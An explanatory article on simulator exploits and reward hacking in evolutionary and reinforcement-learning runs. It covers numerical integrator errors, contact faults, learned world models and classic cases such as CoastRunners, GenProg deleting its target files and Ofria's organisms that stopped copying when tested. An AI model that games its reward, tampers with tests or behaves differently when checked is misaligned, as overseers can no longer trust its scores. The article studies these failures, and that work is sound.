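# Sudden discovery of physics and simulator exploits in evolutionary and reinforcement-learning runs

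## What is a simulator exploit, and what makes its discovery sudden?

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. After about 380 million games, the seekers began to climb onto boxes and ride them across the floor to the hiders' shelters. The researchers had expected no more new strategies by then, and they had not intended agents to be able to push themselves along while standing on a box.

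A simulator exploit is a behaviour that earns a high score through a fault or an unintended mechanic in a simulated world or the software around it. A simulator is a program that calculates how a small artificial world changes over a series of short time steps. Researchers train and evolve agents in simulators because trials there are cheap and usually run much faster than real time. Simulated worlds differ from the real one in small ways, however, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020) describes how evolution can find such minor flaws and amplify them.

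Most known cases were published as anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 from 90 submissions, after years in which such stories had spread mostly by word of mouth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) followed with 26 from machine learning more broadly, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. Both collections also include legitimate successes. The anecdotes usually describe what the agent did and often give its score, but they seldom record when the behaviour first appeared or how fast it spread. Without those two facts, it is hard to call a discovery sudden.

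### How the two kinds of run work

An evolutionary run starts from a population of candidate solutions, each a list of numbers or a piece of code that defines a design or a controller. A fitness function, which the researcher writes in advance, scores every candidate. For a legged robot, the obvious score is the distance it walks before it falls. Selection keeps the high scorers as parents, and mutation copies them with small random changes. The copies form the next population, and the cycle repeats.

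Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used one of the simplest evolutionary algorithms to train a neural network with roughly 1.7 million adjustable numbers to play Atari video games. In each generation, the program made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to each, let each play one episode (a complete attempt at the game), and took a weighted average of the 50 best as the next network.

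Reinforcement learning usually improves one policy instead of a population. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, nearly always a neural network that takes in the state of the world and outputs a probability for each possible action. The agent collects reward as it plays an episode. In hide-and-seek, an episode lasted 240 time steps, and once the game proper had begun, the hiders received 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them. Santana (2025) notes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that writing a good controller by hand is notoriously difficult. Reinforcement learning is attractive because a human expert only has to supply the reward.

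After a batch of episodes comes the update. One basic form of it, called REINFORCE, appears in the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} \, G_t^{(i)} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(i)} \mid s_t^{(i)}\big)$$

Here θ stands for the numbers inside the network, π for the policy and M for the number of episodes in the batch. The last factor is the direction to shift θ to make action *a* more likely in state *s*. The return *G* is the reward the agent collected from that time step onward, γ is a discount that gives later steps less weight, and α sets the size of each update. The update makes actions that came before a high return more likely and actions that came before a low return less likely.

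Only the score passes from the simulated world into evolutionary selection or a reinforcement-learning update, so a metre that a robot gains through an arithmetic error counts as much as a metre it gains by walking. Neither procedure can directly strengthen a behaviour that has not yet happened, so a mutation or a random choice of actions must first produce the exploit, or at least a part of it that raises the score, by accident.

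### A faulty world or a badly chosen reward

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course, with no direct reward for progress around it. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on the game's score. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Clark and Amodei published that average and footage of the boat but no training curve, so it is unknown whether the circling appeared suddenly or developed over many updates.

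The game worked correctly, because its rules provided for the targets to come back and allowed the boat to collect the points. The mistake was to use those points as the reward, on the assumption that they would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) treats the case as one of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps. On this account, the reward for targets changed the optimal policy, so that going in circles became the correct solution to the task as set. The boat is therefore an example of a badly chosen reward, not a simulator exploit.

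Researchers often call both problems reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues separate them by remedy. The remedy for a flawed reward is generally to change what earns reward, while a loose environment generally needs a bug fix or an explicit rule where the designers had relied on common sense. They also call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because reward and world define the task jointly. In CoastRunners, for example, they think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the pylons had been laid out a little differently or there had been no lagoon, even with the same reward.

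The line between a simulator exploit and reward hacking can be thin, as a case from the strategy game StarCraft II shows. Researchers had built training software around the game so that learning agents could command small armies. The agents learned to run out of the area that the software controlled, at which point StarCraft's built-in computer player took over their units and fought rather well. The team fixed the boundary. Dharna and colleagues say the same behaviour would have counted as reward hacking if the team had instead left the boundary alone and penalised agents for leaving.

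A behaviour seems to be best classed as an exploit if the people who built the simulated world would say, on seeing it, that their software had gone wrong. This is a steadier test than the repair somebody happened to choose. By this test, reappearing targets are normal. Karl Sims, who evolved block-bodied virtual creatures in the 1990s, saw both kinds of case in one project. When he rewarded speed over the ground, some creatures grew tall and fell over; the physics was sound, but the fitness function was poor. Some of his swimmers, however, propelled themselves using an error in the simulator's arithmetic. The test will not settle every case, because an "unintended mechanic" can work exactly as somebody coded it even though nobody thought it through, and reasonable people will disagree about whether that means the software has gone wrong.

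### Five kinds of exploit

Exploits of the world differ in where the fault sits:

- Numerical error: the simulator's arithmetic drifts away from the physics it stands for, as when Sims's swimmers twitched small body parts very fast and gained free propulsion from the accumulated error.
- Contact fault: the code that handles touching objects fails, as when hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle and it went through the wall.
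- Game bug: the game's own program misbehaves, as in the Atari game Q\*bert, where a certain way of finishing the first level makes the platforms blink and the points pour in.
- Gap between the training software and the game: the two programs disagree about who is in charge of what, as in the StarCraft case.
- Error in a learned simulator: a neural network that has learned to imitate a game predicts it wrongly, as when an agent inside an imitation of the shooter *Doom* moved in such a way that the monsters never fired.

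### First occurrence, onset and recognition

"Sudden" can refer to three different moments. The first occurrence is the first episode in which the exploit happens, whether or not anyone notices. Recognition is the moment when the researchers realise where the score comes from. Between them, as a rule, lies the onset, for which Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, supply an exact definition. They study language models that learn to cheat on coding exercises, and they write $H_t$ for the exploit rate, the fraction of episodes at training step *t* that contain the cheat. Onset is then

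$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\}$$

that is, the first training step at which at least half of the episodes use the exploit. The one-half is a convention (their general formula takes any threshold), but it gives a number that one can compare between runs.

Suppose a simulated walker plays 1,000 episodes at every training step. When it walks as intended, it scores about 100 points per episode for covering about 100 metres, and its record is 120 points. A fault in the ground contact lets it shoot off without walking and score 1,100 points, so using the exploit adds 1,000 points to its usual score.

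| Training step | Exploit rate | Best score so far | Average score | Metres really walked (average) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 0 | 120 | 100 | 100 | |
| 200 | 0.1% | 1,100 | 101 | 99.9 | First occurrence |
| 400 | 1% | 1,100 | 110 | 99 | |
| 500 | 10% | 1,100 | 200 | 90 | |
| 520 | 50% | 1,100 | 600 | 50 | Onset |
| 550 | 95% | 1,100 | 1,050 | 5 | |
| 700 | 99% | 1,100 | 1,090 | 1 | Recognition: someone watches a video |

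Between steps 200 and 400, the exploit rate grows tenfold, but the average score moves by only nine points, a change that ordinary noise would hide in most runs. The average then climbs from 200 to 1,050 within fifty steps. A researcher who looks only at the average sees a long flat stretch and then a sudden rise. Someone who watches the video at step 700 discovers the exploit then, although the behaviour had been spreading for 500 steps.

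GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them. In one experiment, its fitness function compared each program's output with target files on disk. Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared. One candidate had deleted the target files, and with nothing left to compare, the test gave full marks to that candidate and all its peers. This single accident changed the test for the whole population, so scores must have jumped very soon after the exploit first occurred. Recognizing it took only a manual look at the programs, which were plainly still broken. The account is an anecdote without a published curve, but the mechanism implies a real jump.

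In the StarCraft case, Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that rewards were rising and the team thought training was going as planned until they looked at what the agents were doing. He gives no dates, so it is unclear how long after the rise in reward they recognized the exploit.

An anecdote about one run also can't show how much the timing depends on chance, even if it dates the onset precisely. Deng and colleagues found that onset varied substantially between repeated runs of the same training recipe.

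### Best score, average score and true performance

The columns of the invented table correspond to three curves that a run may report. The best score so far is the highest that any episode or candidate has reached. It can never fall, and one lucky episode can raise it, so a high-scoring exploit looks abrupt on this curve however slowly it spreads afterwards. The average score is the mean over episodes or over the population, and it moves only as the exploit becomes common. Both are measured performance, which the run records and optimises. True performance is how well the agent does what its designers wanted. In the table, it falls while the other two rise.

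In Q\*bert, an agent's best score was far above its average. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' agent used the blinking-platform bug to score close to a million points, against an earlier record of around 24,000. But when they ran the same trained network 30 times from slightly different starting positions, 22 attempts scored low. The mean was 263,242, with a spread of 433,050. Two further training runs with the same method ended with means of 16,673 and 5,137. The agent used the exploit in 8 of the 30 attempts, or about 27 percent, so on this evidence one of the best-known exploits in the literature had not reached onset in the strict sense when training stopped.

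Chrabaszcz and colleagues published training curves, but their method limited what the curves could show. The program tested the current network twice per generation, and the researchers then filtered out noise for the plot. If each test had the same 8-in-30 chance of triggering the bug, both tests would have missed it in more than half of the generations ((22/30)² ≈ 0.54).

Researchers most need a curve of true performance, but it is the one they least often have. Sometimes nobody can write true performance as a formula, which is why researchers chose a stand-in for the reward. In other cases they can measure it but can't train on it. The dungeon game NetHack has a clear winning condition, but agents meet it too rarely to learn from it, so researchers commonly train on the game's points instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters.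 This would have been obvious from a plot of games won, but not from a plot of points.

Competition between learning teams adds another difficulty. One team's gain is the other's loss, so a flat average reward may mean that both are improving. Baker and colleagues warn that reward alone is not a sufficient measure in such settings, and that a team can learn a new skill without its reward changing.

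## Why can agents gain free energy or pass through walls in a simulator?

Agents can exploit simulated physics because a physics engine, the part of a simulator that calculates motion, moves bodies in discrete time steps rather than continuously. At each step, the engine adds up the forces on a body (gravity, drag, motors, contact) and divides by its mass to get an acceleration. It then uses the acceleration to update the body's velocity and position to their values one time step *h* later.

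A real spring pulls harder as it stretches, but a simulated one pulls with the same force until the next calculation. Such out-of-date forces can create energy. A simple engine also checks which bodies overlap only at the moments when it calculates forces, so it may miss a collision that happens between two checks.

### How a time step creates energy

The rule for the update is the integrator. The simplest one, explicit Euler, uses only old values on the right-hand side:

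$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,a_t, \qquad x_{t+h} = x_t + h\,v_t$$

Take a body that swings on a frictionless spring with frequency ω, in radians per second. Its acceleration is −ω²x, and its energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), where the first term is the energy of motion and the second is the energy in the spring. In reality, E never changes. After one step of explicit Euler it is

$$E_{t+h} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(v - h\omega^2 x)^2 + \omega^2 (x + h v)^2\right]$$

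When one multiplies this out, the two terms that contain *xv* cancel, and the rest is

$$E_{t+h} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_t$$

The energy therefore grows at every step, wherever the body is in its swing. On a plot of *v* against ωx, the true motion follows a circle, but each Euler step follows a tangent to that circle and so always ends slightly outside it.

With a step of 0.01 s and ω = 5, a little less than one swing per second, the factor is 1.0025. The body's energy grows by about 28 percent in 100 steps, or one simulated second. With ω = 50, the factor is 1.25, and the energy reaches about 9.3 times its starting value in ten steps. The faster body's exponential rate of energy growth is about 90 times the slower one's. A researcher who tests such an engine only at ordinary walking speeds could easily miss the fault.

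### The swimmers that twitched

Sims's first simulator for swimming creatures used a simple Euler method, which, according to Lehman and colleagues, worked well for typical motion. The formula explains why the swimmers had to twitch quickly to gain energy from the method's errors. The need for quick movement probably also explains why the twitching parts were small. In Sims's world, a joint's strength grew with the cross-section of the parts it joined, while their mass grew with their volume. A small part was therefore strong for its weight and could change direction fast. The swimmers used the energy they gained from the errors to push against the water, and selection kept the fastest swimmers.

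Unlike a frictionless spring, a creature in water is subject to drag, which may have added to the effect. An explicit step multiplies the speed of a coasting part by 1 − hb/m, where *h* is the time step, *b* the drag strength and *m* the mass. If hb/m is greater than 2, the part reverses at every step and moves faster each time. Small parts are again the most susceptible, since they have a lot of surface for their mass. Lehman and colleagues don't give the time step or the rate of twitching, so we can't tell which mechanism contributed more.

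They don't give a fitness curve either, so it's unknown how abruptly the swimmers' scores rose. Much of the surviving evidence is video, including a reel of outtakes with "unexpected methods of cheating" that Sims links to in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*. By the time Sims published the project in 1994, he was using a more accurate integrator that estimated its own error and adjusted the time step accordingly.

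### A small change that stops the growth

Semi-implicit Euler calculates the new velocity first and then uses it, instead of the old one, to move the body:

$$v_{t+h} = v_t - h\omega^2 x_t, \qquad x_{t+h} = x_t + h\,v_{t+h}$$

For the same oscillator, this rule keeps the quantity v² + ω²x² − hω²xv exactly constant. The first two terms are twice the energy, and the last can never be larger than hω times the energy. As long as hω is below 2, the highest energy in a run can therefore exceed the lowest by at most a factor of

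$$\frac{1 + h\omega/2}{1 - h\omega/2}$$

For ω = 50 and h = 0.01 s, this bound is about 1.67. The energy fluctuates within it however long the run lasts, whereas explicit Euler exceeds it in three steps. At hω = 2 the bound disappears. At hω = 2.5 the energy soon grows about sixteenfold per step, so the better rule also fails badly if part of the model is stiff enough.

MuJoCo is a physics engine that many robotics researchers use. The *Computation* chapter of its manual gives the same limit on the timestep *h*, which should stay below about 2/ω, where ω is the highest natural frequency in the model. The documentation of featherstone, a small physics library, likewise describes energy as drifting upward under explicit Euler and oscillating within bounds under the semi-implicit rule.

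### Sinking into the floor and skipping walls

A simple way to model contact is to let bodies overlap slightly and push them apart with a stiff spring. Suppose a body of mass *m* and speed *v* is just touching the floor at the end of a step. The spring exerts no force yet, so the body travels a distance *vh* into the floor before anything slows it down. A spring of stiffness *k* then holds energy ½k(vh)², while the body still has its kinetic energy of ½mv². The ratio of the two is

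$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}k(vh)^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2} = \frac{k h^2}{m}$$

For k = 100,000 N/m, m = 1 kg and h = 0.01 s, the ratio kh²/m is 10. A real floor takes the energy for its compression from the body's motion, but here the floor is compressed without slowing the body. The spring can then return up to ten times the kinetic energy with which the body arrived, even if the engine calculates the rebound perfectly. For a mass on a spring, k/m equals ω², so the ratio equals h²ω², the fraction by which explicit Euler increases the energy at each step.

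The error is larger in a coarse engine, which applies the force at depth *vh* for one whole step and so changes the velocity by 10*v*. The body leaves the floor at nine times its arrival speed, with 81 times the kinetic energy.

Semi-implicit Euler can still add energy, even within its stability limit, because contact switches the spring on and off partway through a step. With hω = 0.5, a body that reaches the surface exactly at the end of a step bounces off with about 4.5 percent more energy than it had on arrival. A body that arrives at another point in the step can lose energy. Selection or reinforcement can favour movements that repeatedly time contact to gain energy, even though the errors may look like harmless noise on average.

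Nick Cheney's evolved soft robots show how much the time step matters. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator used larger steps for creatures with fewer cells, on the assumption that smaller creatures were more stable. Some creatures evolved to have only a few cells. The step was then large enough for their lowest cells to sink into the ground between calculations, and the force that pushed the cells out made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly. In the spring model, the free energy grows with the square of the time step *h*, so doubling the step would quadruple the energy. The report on Cheney's robots is an anecdote with a picture and no fitness curve.

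A body can also pass through a thin wall because the simulator checks for overlap only once per step. If *vh* is greater than the wall's thickness, a small body can be in front of the wall at one check and behind it at the next, with no overlap at either. Engineers call this tunnelling. At 20 m/s and a step of 0.01 s, the body moves 20 cm at a time and can skip a 10 cm wall. A longer body has to cover the wall's thickness plus its own length in one step. Bodies can also get through without moving fast, as the ramps in hide-and-seek showed, because the code that pushes overlapping bodies apart can push one out on the wrong side.

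### What current engines do

Current engines avoid the crudest of these faults. MuJoCo does not support explicit Euler and presents it only for teaching, because the semi-implicit rule is "strictly better". Its recommended integrator, implicitfast, also accounts for how forces such as damping change with velocity during the step. The open-source engine DART uses semi-implicit Euler by default, according to its *Numerical Methods Primer*.

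DART updates the velocities, calculates the impulses that keep bodies from moving into each other, and only then updates the positions. MuJoCo allows a slight overlap, but finds the contact forces by solving an optimisation problem that takes account of all the other forces on the bodies. Neither engine relies on a plain contact spring. According to MuJoCo's manual, a spring and damper alone are unstable because their force depends only on position and velocity and doesn't account for other forces, so every step introduces an error that the next one has to correct. Another engine, Newton, can also run a version of MuJoCo's solver, as its *MuJoCo Integration* describes.

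Simulators can still create free energy. According to MuJoCo's manual, a fast-spinning body of uneven shape can gain energy when an integrator treats rotational forces explicitly, and the developers have added a correction for bodies that spin freely. One of MuJoCo's example models, a complicated pendulum, still diverges quickly under the recommended integrator. DART's developers list missed collisions of fast bodies among the likely effects of a large time step.

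### What smaller steps and better integrators cure, and what they cost

A smaller time step helps with every fault described so far, but not equally. Cutting *h* from 0.01 s to 0.001 s reduces the contact ratio in the example from 10 to 0.1, and a body must move ten times as fast to skip the same wall. Explicit Euler improves less because its error per step is smaller but occurs ten times as often. At ω = 50, it still multiplies the energy by about 12 every simulated second.

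A time step ten times smaller takes ten times as many calculations, and so more computing time. This may not matter to someone who wants to watch a robot in real time, but it matters a great deal to someone who trains an agent over hundreds of millions of episodes. MuJoCo's manual says of optimisation that "there is no such thing as fast-enough simulation". The users with the most reason to choose a large step are therefore also running a search that can find the errors it causes.

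The fourth-order Runge–Kutta integrator calculates forces four times per step, so each step takes more computation. For energy-conserving systems, MuJoCo's developers found it more accurate and more stable than their single-step methods, even when those used a quarter of the time step to equalize computation. But implicit methods can be much more stable when there are large forces that depend on velocity, such as strong damping.

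Fully implicit Euler, which uses the acceleration at the end of the step, errs in the opposite direction, dividing the oscillator's energy by 1 + h²ω² at every step. This removes the free energy, but fast movements then die away too soon in the simulation where a robot learns, and an agent rewarded for coming to rest could exploit that. Since September 2026, MuJoCo has offered an integrator that treats springs similarly and stays stable with stiff springs at steps far beyond the usual limit. If a contact is too stiff for the step to resolve, the engine by default substitutes a softer one that does not bounce. According to the manual, the drawback is extra damping, which grows with the step.

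An integrator cannot correct mistakes in how the simulated world is specified. For example, MuJoCo lets users define damping by a formula, but it does not check for coefficients that make the "damping" add energy. Cheney's rule for choosing the time step was also a design decision, so a more accurate integrator alone would not have changed it.

### Simulators that a neural network has learned

A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action, so it has no equations of motion to check. To simulate an episode, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input.

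In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a learned simulator of a scenario in the shooter *Doom* where the player must dodge fireballs. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, trained a network on them to predict the next frame and whether the player would die, and evolved a small controller entirely inside this simulator. The score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the controller found a trick that kept the monsters from firing, though it worked in only some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that extinguished it.

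The controller could find and exploit the fault more easily because its inputs included the network's internal state. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory as well as the screen.

Their remedy was to make the imitation less predictable. The network outputs probabilities for what comes next, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the program draws from them. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it over 100 episodes of the real game:

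| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the controller survives almost to the limit inside the model but does no better than random play in the real game. At that setting the model almost always sampled the most likely continuation, so the monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did, and the agent could get a near-perfect score without discovering an exploit. The rows above 1.00 are more informative. More noise makes faults harder to use reliably, and performance in the real game peaks at 1.15. Above that, the model becomes too hard to learn in. The scores describe finished controllers, so they don't show when the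 exploit first occurred or how fast it spread.

Some vulnerability of this kind is close to inevitable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers a true world *T* and a model of it *T′*, and writes *J* for the total reward that a policy can expect, with later rewards counting for less. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the two worlds rank in opposite order:

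$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

The paper proves that such a pair essentially always exists in large sets of policies, unless the two worlds rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and it doesn't show that training will find the pair or that the loss would be large. The definition doesn't require *T′* to be a neural network, so it also covers a hand-written physics engine.

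The clearest recent case comes from Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*. Kieto trained a policy to control a whole team in a five-against-five hero battle game, and the training took place only inside a learned model of the game. After every update, Kieto had the policy play 60 games per side in the real game to measure its true performance. Two runs repeatedly climbed to about 30 wins out of 60 and then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. Judged by the reward inside the model, the policy meanwhile seemed to be improving steadily. Over one such collapse, that reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins, and no other quantity Kieto measured inside the model correlated much better.

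The policy was learning to stop fighting because the model gave too much experience for safe play and the reward penalised deaths. Removing the penalty for deaths delayed the collapse by about ten updates, which suggests that both the reward and the model's error contributed to it.

The usual measures of a model's accuracy are a poor guide to whether it will prevent exploits. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) tested 18 fine-tuned copies of a published model of a four-legged robot. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, yet policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. The policies were tested in a conventional physics engine, not on a real robot. A failed policy also may not have exploited anything, since it may have learned to walk in a body slightly different from the one it was tested in.

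*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes repairing a model by asking people which of two imagined sequences looks more physically realistic. In its example maze, one path clips through a wall and reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven. In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. A program that knew the true rules made these comparisons in place of people, and the test did not measure whether an agent stopped using the remaining errors.

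Shorter imagined episodes also help, because prediction errors have less time to build up. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that plans a short distance ahead and replans at every step. On one task, swinging a simulated two-link pendulum upright, the predicted and actual returns differed little, and the paper suggests this was probably because of the short planning horizon. But a short imagined episode leaves out the distant consequences of the agent's actions.

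Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *WoVR*, where they trained robot-arm policies in a learned video simulator that could show a successful grasp where the real arm would fail. To reduce such errors, they started some imagined episodes close to the critical moments of a task and retrained the simulator on fresh attempts by the improved policy. On one real arm, average success over three tasks rose from 51.1 to 80.0 percent. An earlier method that trained in a video model without these measures reached 64.5 percent. On a second arm, average success rose only from 15.5 to 28.9 percent.

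Kieto also retrained the model on the policy's newest real games and penalised the policy for straying far from the version that had done best in real games so far. The collapses stopped with both measures in place, and the final policy won 70.2 percent of 600 fresh games from one side of the map, up from 33.7 percent. It won none from the other side, where the game's standard computer player also won none against itself. The training loop played about 46,000 real games, mostly to decide which version of the policy to keep, so it lost much of the saving that a simulator is supposed to provide.

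## What exploits have evolutionary runs found?

Lehman and colleagues collected most of the known evolutionary cases directly from the researchers who ran the experiments. In some, the fitness function rewarded the wrong thing. In others, the search exploited a bug or found a legitimate solution that the researchers had thought impossible. Several of the best-known cases therefore involve no simulator fault.

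### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

Sims gave each of his block-bodied creatures a small neural network that turned its joints. He measured the fitness of land creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snakelike movements, but got tall, stiff creatures that fell over when the test began. Some of them added a somersault to travel further.

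A simple model explains why height raised the score. When a stiff column of height *H* topples about its foot, its centre moves sideways by *H*/2. Averaged over ten seconds, this gives a speed of *H*/20, so a column twice as tall scores twice as much. Selection could therefore have lengthened the body gradually, with no jump in the scores. A video and pictures of the creatures survive, but Lehman and colleagues give no scores or curve. Sims removed the advantage by letting each creature collapse before the measurement started.

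Peter Krcah later evolved jumping creatures in a different simulator and encountered a similar trick twice. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a motionless tower. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest, and some creatures improved their jumps nearly tenfold. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung high into the air as the body turned over. A video of this survives too.

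Krcah's creatures obeyed the simulated physics, as Sims's falling ones had, but Sims's jumpers exploited a bug. When they touched corners of two body parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw them into the air. Like the twitching swimmers, they gained energy from a fault in the simulator, which Sims had to patch.

In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved a large stock of gaits in simulation so that a six-legged robot could adapt quickly to damage. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, sorts gaits into cells by the fraction of time each foot spends on the ground and keeps the fastest gait it has found for each cell. It found a gait even for the cell in which no foot ever touches the ground, which the team had thought would have to stay empty. When the researchers watched the video, they saw the robot flip onto its back and walk on its elbows.

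Lehman and colleagues class this gait as a valid solution that exceeded expectations, and nothing in their account suggests that the physics failed. The scoring helped a little by ignoring the first few tenths of a second, when the robot was still turning over. Each cell in such an archive is either empty or full, so the program could have logged the generation in which the gait first appeared, but the published anecdote includes only the video and a picture of the finished gait.

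### Overflowing numbers and exhausted memory

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Each aircraft hooked a cable, and the program varied the pressure on two drums attached to it. A good program stopped the aircraft with little mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

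The scores looked too good for such a hard problem. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator, and Lehman and colleagues confirm that the cause was numerical overflow. The programs braked so hard that the force became too large for the computer to store. The stored value rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a landing with no stress. The anecdote's heading calls this floating-point overflow, but the force was probably stored as an integer somewhere in the calculation, because an integer that grows too large can wrap round to zero, while a standard floating-point number becomes infinity.

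The mechanism may also explain why the exploit appeared so early. Below the overflow limit, harder braking means more stress and a worse score, so selection leads away from the exploit. A program therefore has to pass the limit in one step, and the random programs at the start of a run are more likely to do this than later ones already selected for gentle braking. The anecdote doesn't include a score curve, but "almost immediately" suggests that this run had no long flat stretch before the high scores.

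In the same year, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students wrote conventional search programs. One entry was an evolved neural network whose exponential output units let it name squares across a very wide range. It evolved to win many games by immediately naming a square extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

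An exponential unit turns an input of 14 into a coordinate of about 1.2 million. An opponent that stores every square of a board that wide, at one byte each, needs more than a terabyte of memory. The game's rules worked as intended, and the fault was in the other players' software. The surviving account is a recollection that doesn't give the number of wins or the date of the first distant move.

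A repaired simulator can still have other faults. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists patched the model, the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. In the video game *NERO*, where robots evolve while people play, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls. The developers traced it to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. Lehman and colleagues give no scores for either case.

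### Programs that played dead

The clearest description of a flat stretch followed by a rise comes from Charles Ofria's research on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to study how the organisms adapt to frequent mutations without letting them copy themselves faster. After every mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

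Copying rates stayed constant at first, as planned, but later rose. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test did not detect that they copied themselves faster than their parents in the normal environment.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. The organisms kept improving by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half of the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

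Unlike in the other cases, the rise itself revealed the exploit. Ofria had designed the experiment so that the rate could not increase, so any increase was suspicious. In most runs, researchers hope for a rise and have less reason to question it. Lehman and colleagues describe the order of events but don't say how many generations the rate stayed flat or how steeply it rose.

### A radio in place of an oscillator

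Evolution can also exploit physical hardware, where there is no simulator to patch. In 2002, Bird and Layzell reported an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that turns a steady supply of power into a regular wave. Dharna and colleagues retell the experiment in detail. The circuits formed on an "evolvable motherboard", a grid of programmable switches with plug-in components such as transistors. The researchers left out capacitors, which usually control an oscillator's timing, to see whether evolution would find another way to control it.

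The fitness function rewarded a circuit for producing any measurable signal, for coming close to a target frequency of 25 kHz, and for holding its frequency steady. The first criterion let evolution select among circuits before any of them oscillated, and it rewarded even noise.

One circuit reached a nearly perfect score. When the researchers connected an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays a signal over time, they saw rapidly fluctuating frequencies. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby laboratory computers, rather than generating its own signal.

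The fitness test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles of a 25 kHz wave. The radio signals were stable enough over that time to earn a good score. A longer sample would probably have shown that they fluctuated, although a receiver tuned to a steadier source could still have passed.

Since the physics was real, the case is a simulator exploit only in a loose sense. The flaw was in the test, which could not distinguish a signal produced inside the circuit from one picked up from outside. The exploit also depended on the computers in the room. With them switched off, the circuit would have had nothing to amplify. An evolved circuit can depend on its surroundings and still do its intended task. In a related experiment, Adrian Thompson evolved a chip that could distinguish two signals perfectly after 5,000 generations, as he had hoped. But it worked only in the laboratory's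 temperature conditions, and it got worse when he disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit.

Dharna and colleagues report the radio's near-perfect score and the oscilloscope evidence. They don't report a fitness curve, so it is unclear whether fitness jumped when a circuit first picked up a signal or rose gradually as reception improved.

### The blinking platforms of Q\*bert

Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms while enemies give chase, has the best numerical record among the classic cases. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used a canonical evolution strategy to train networks on it and seven other Atari games. They did three runs per game, each on 400 processors for ten hours. In each generation, one processor tested the current network and the other 399 tested 798 mutated copies, two each.

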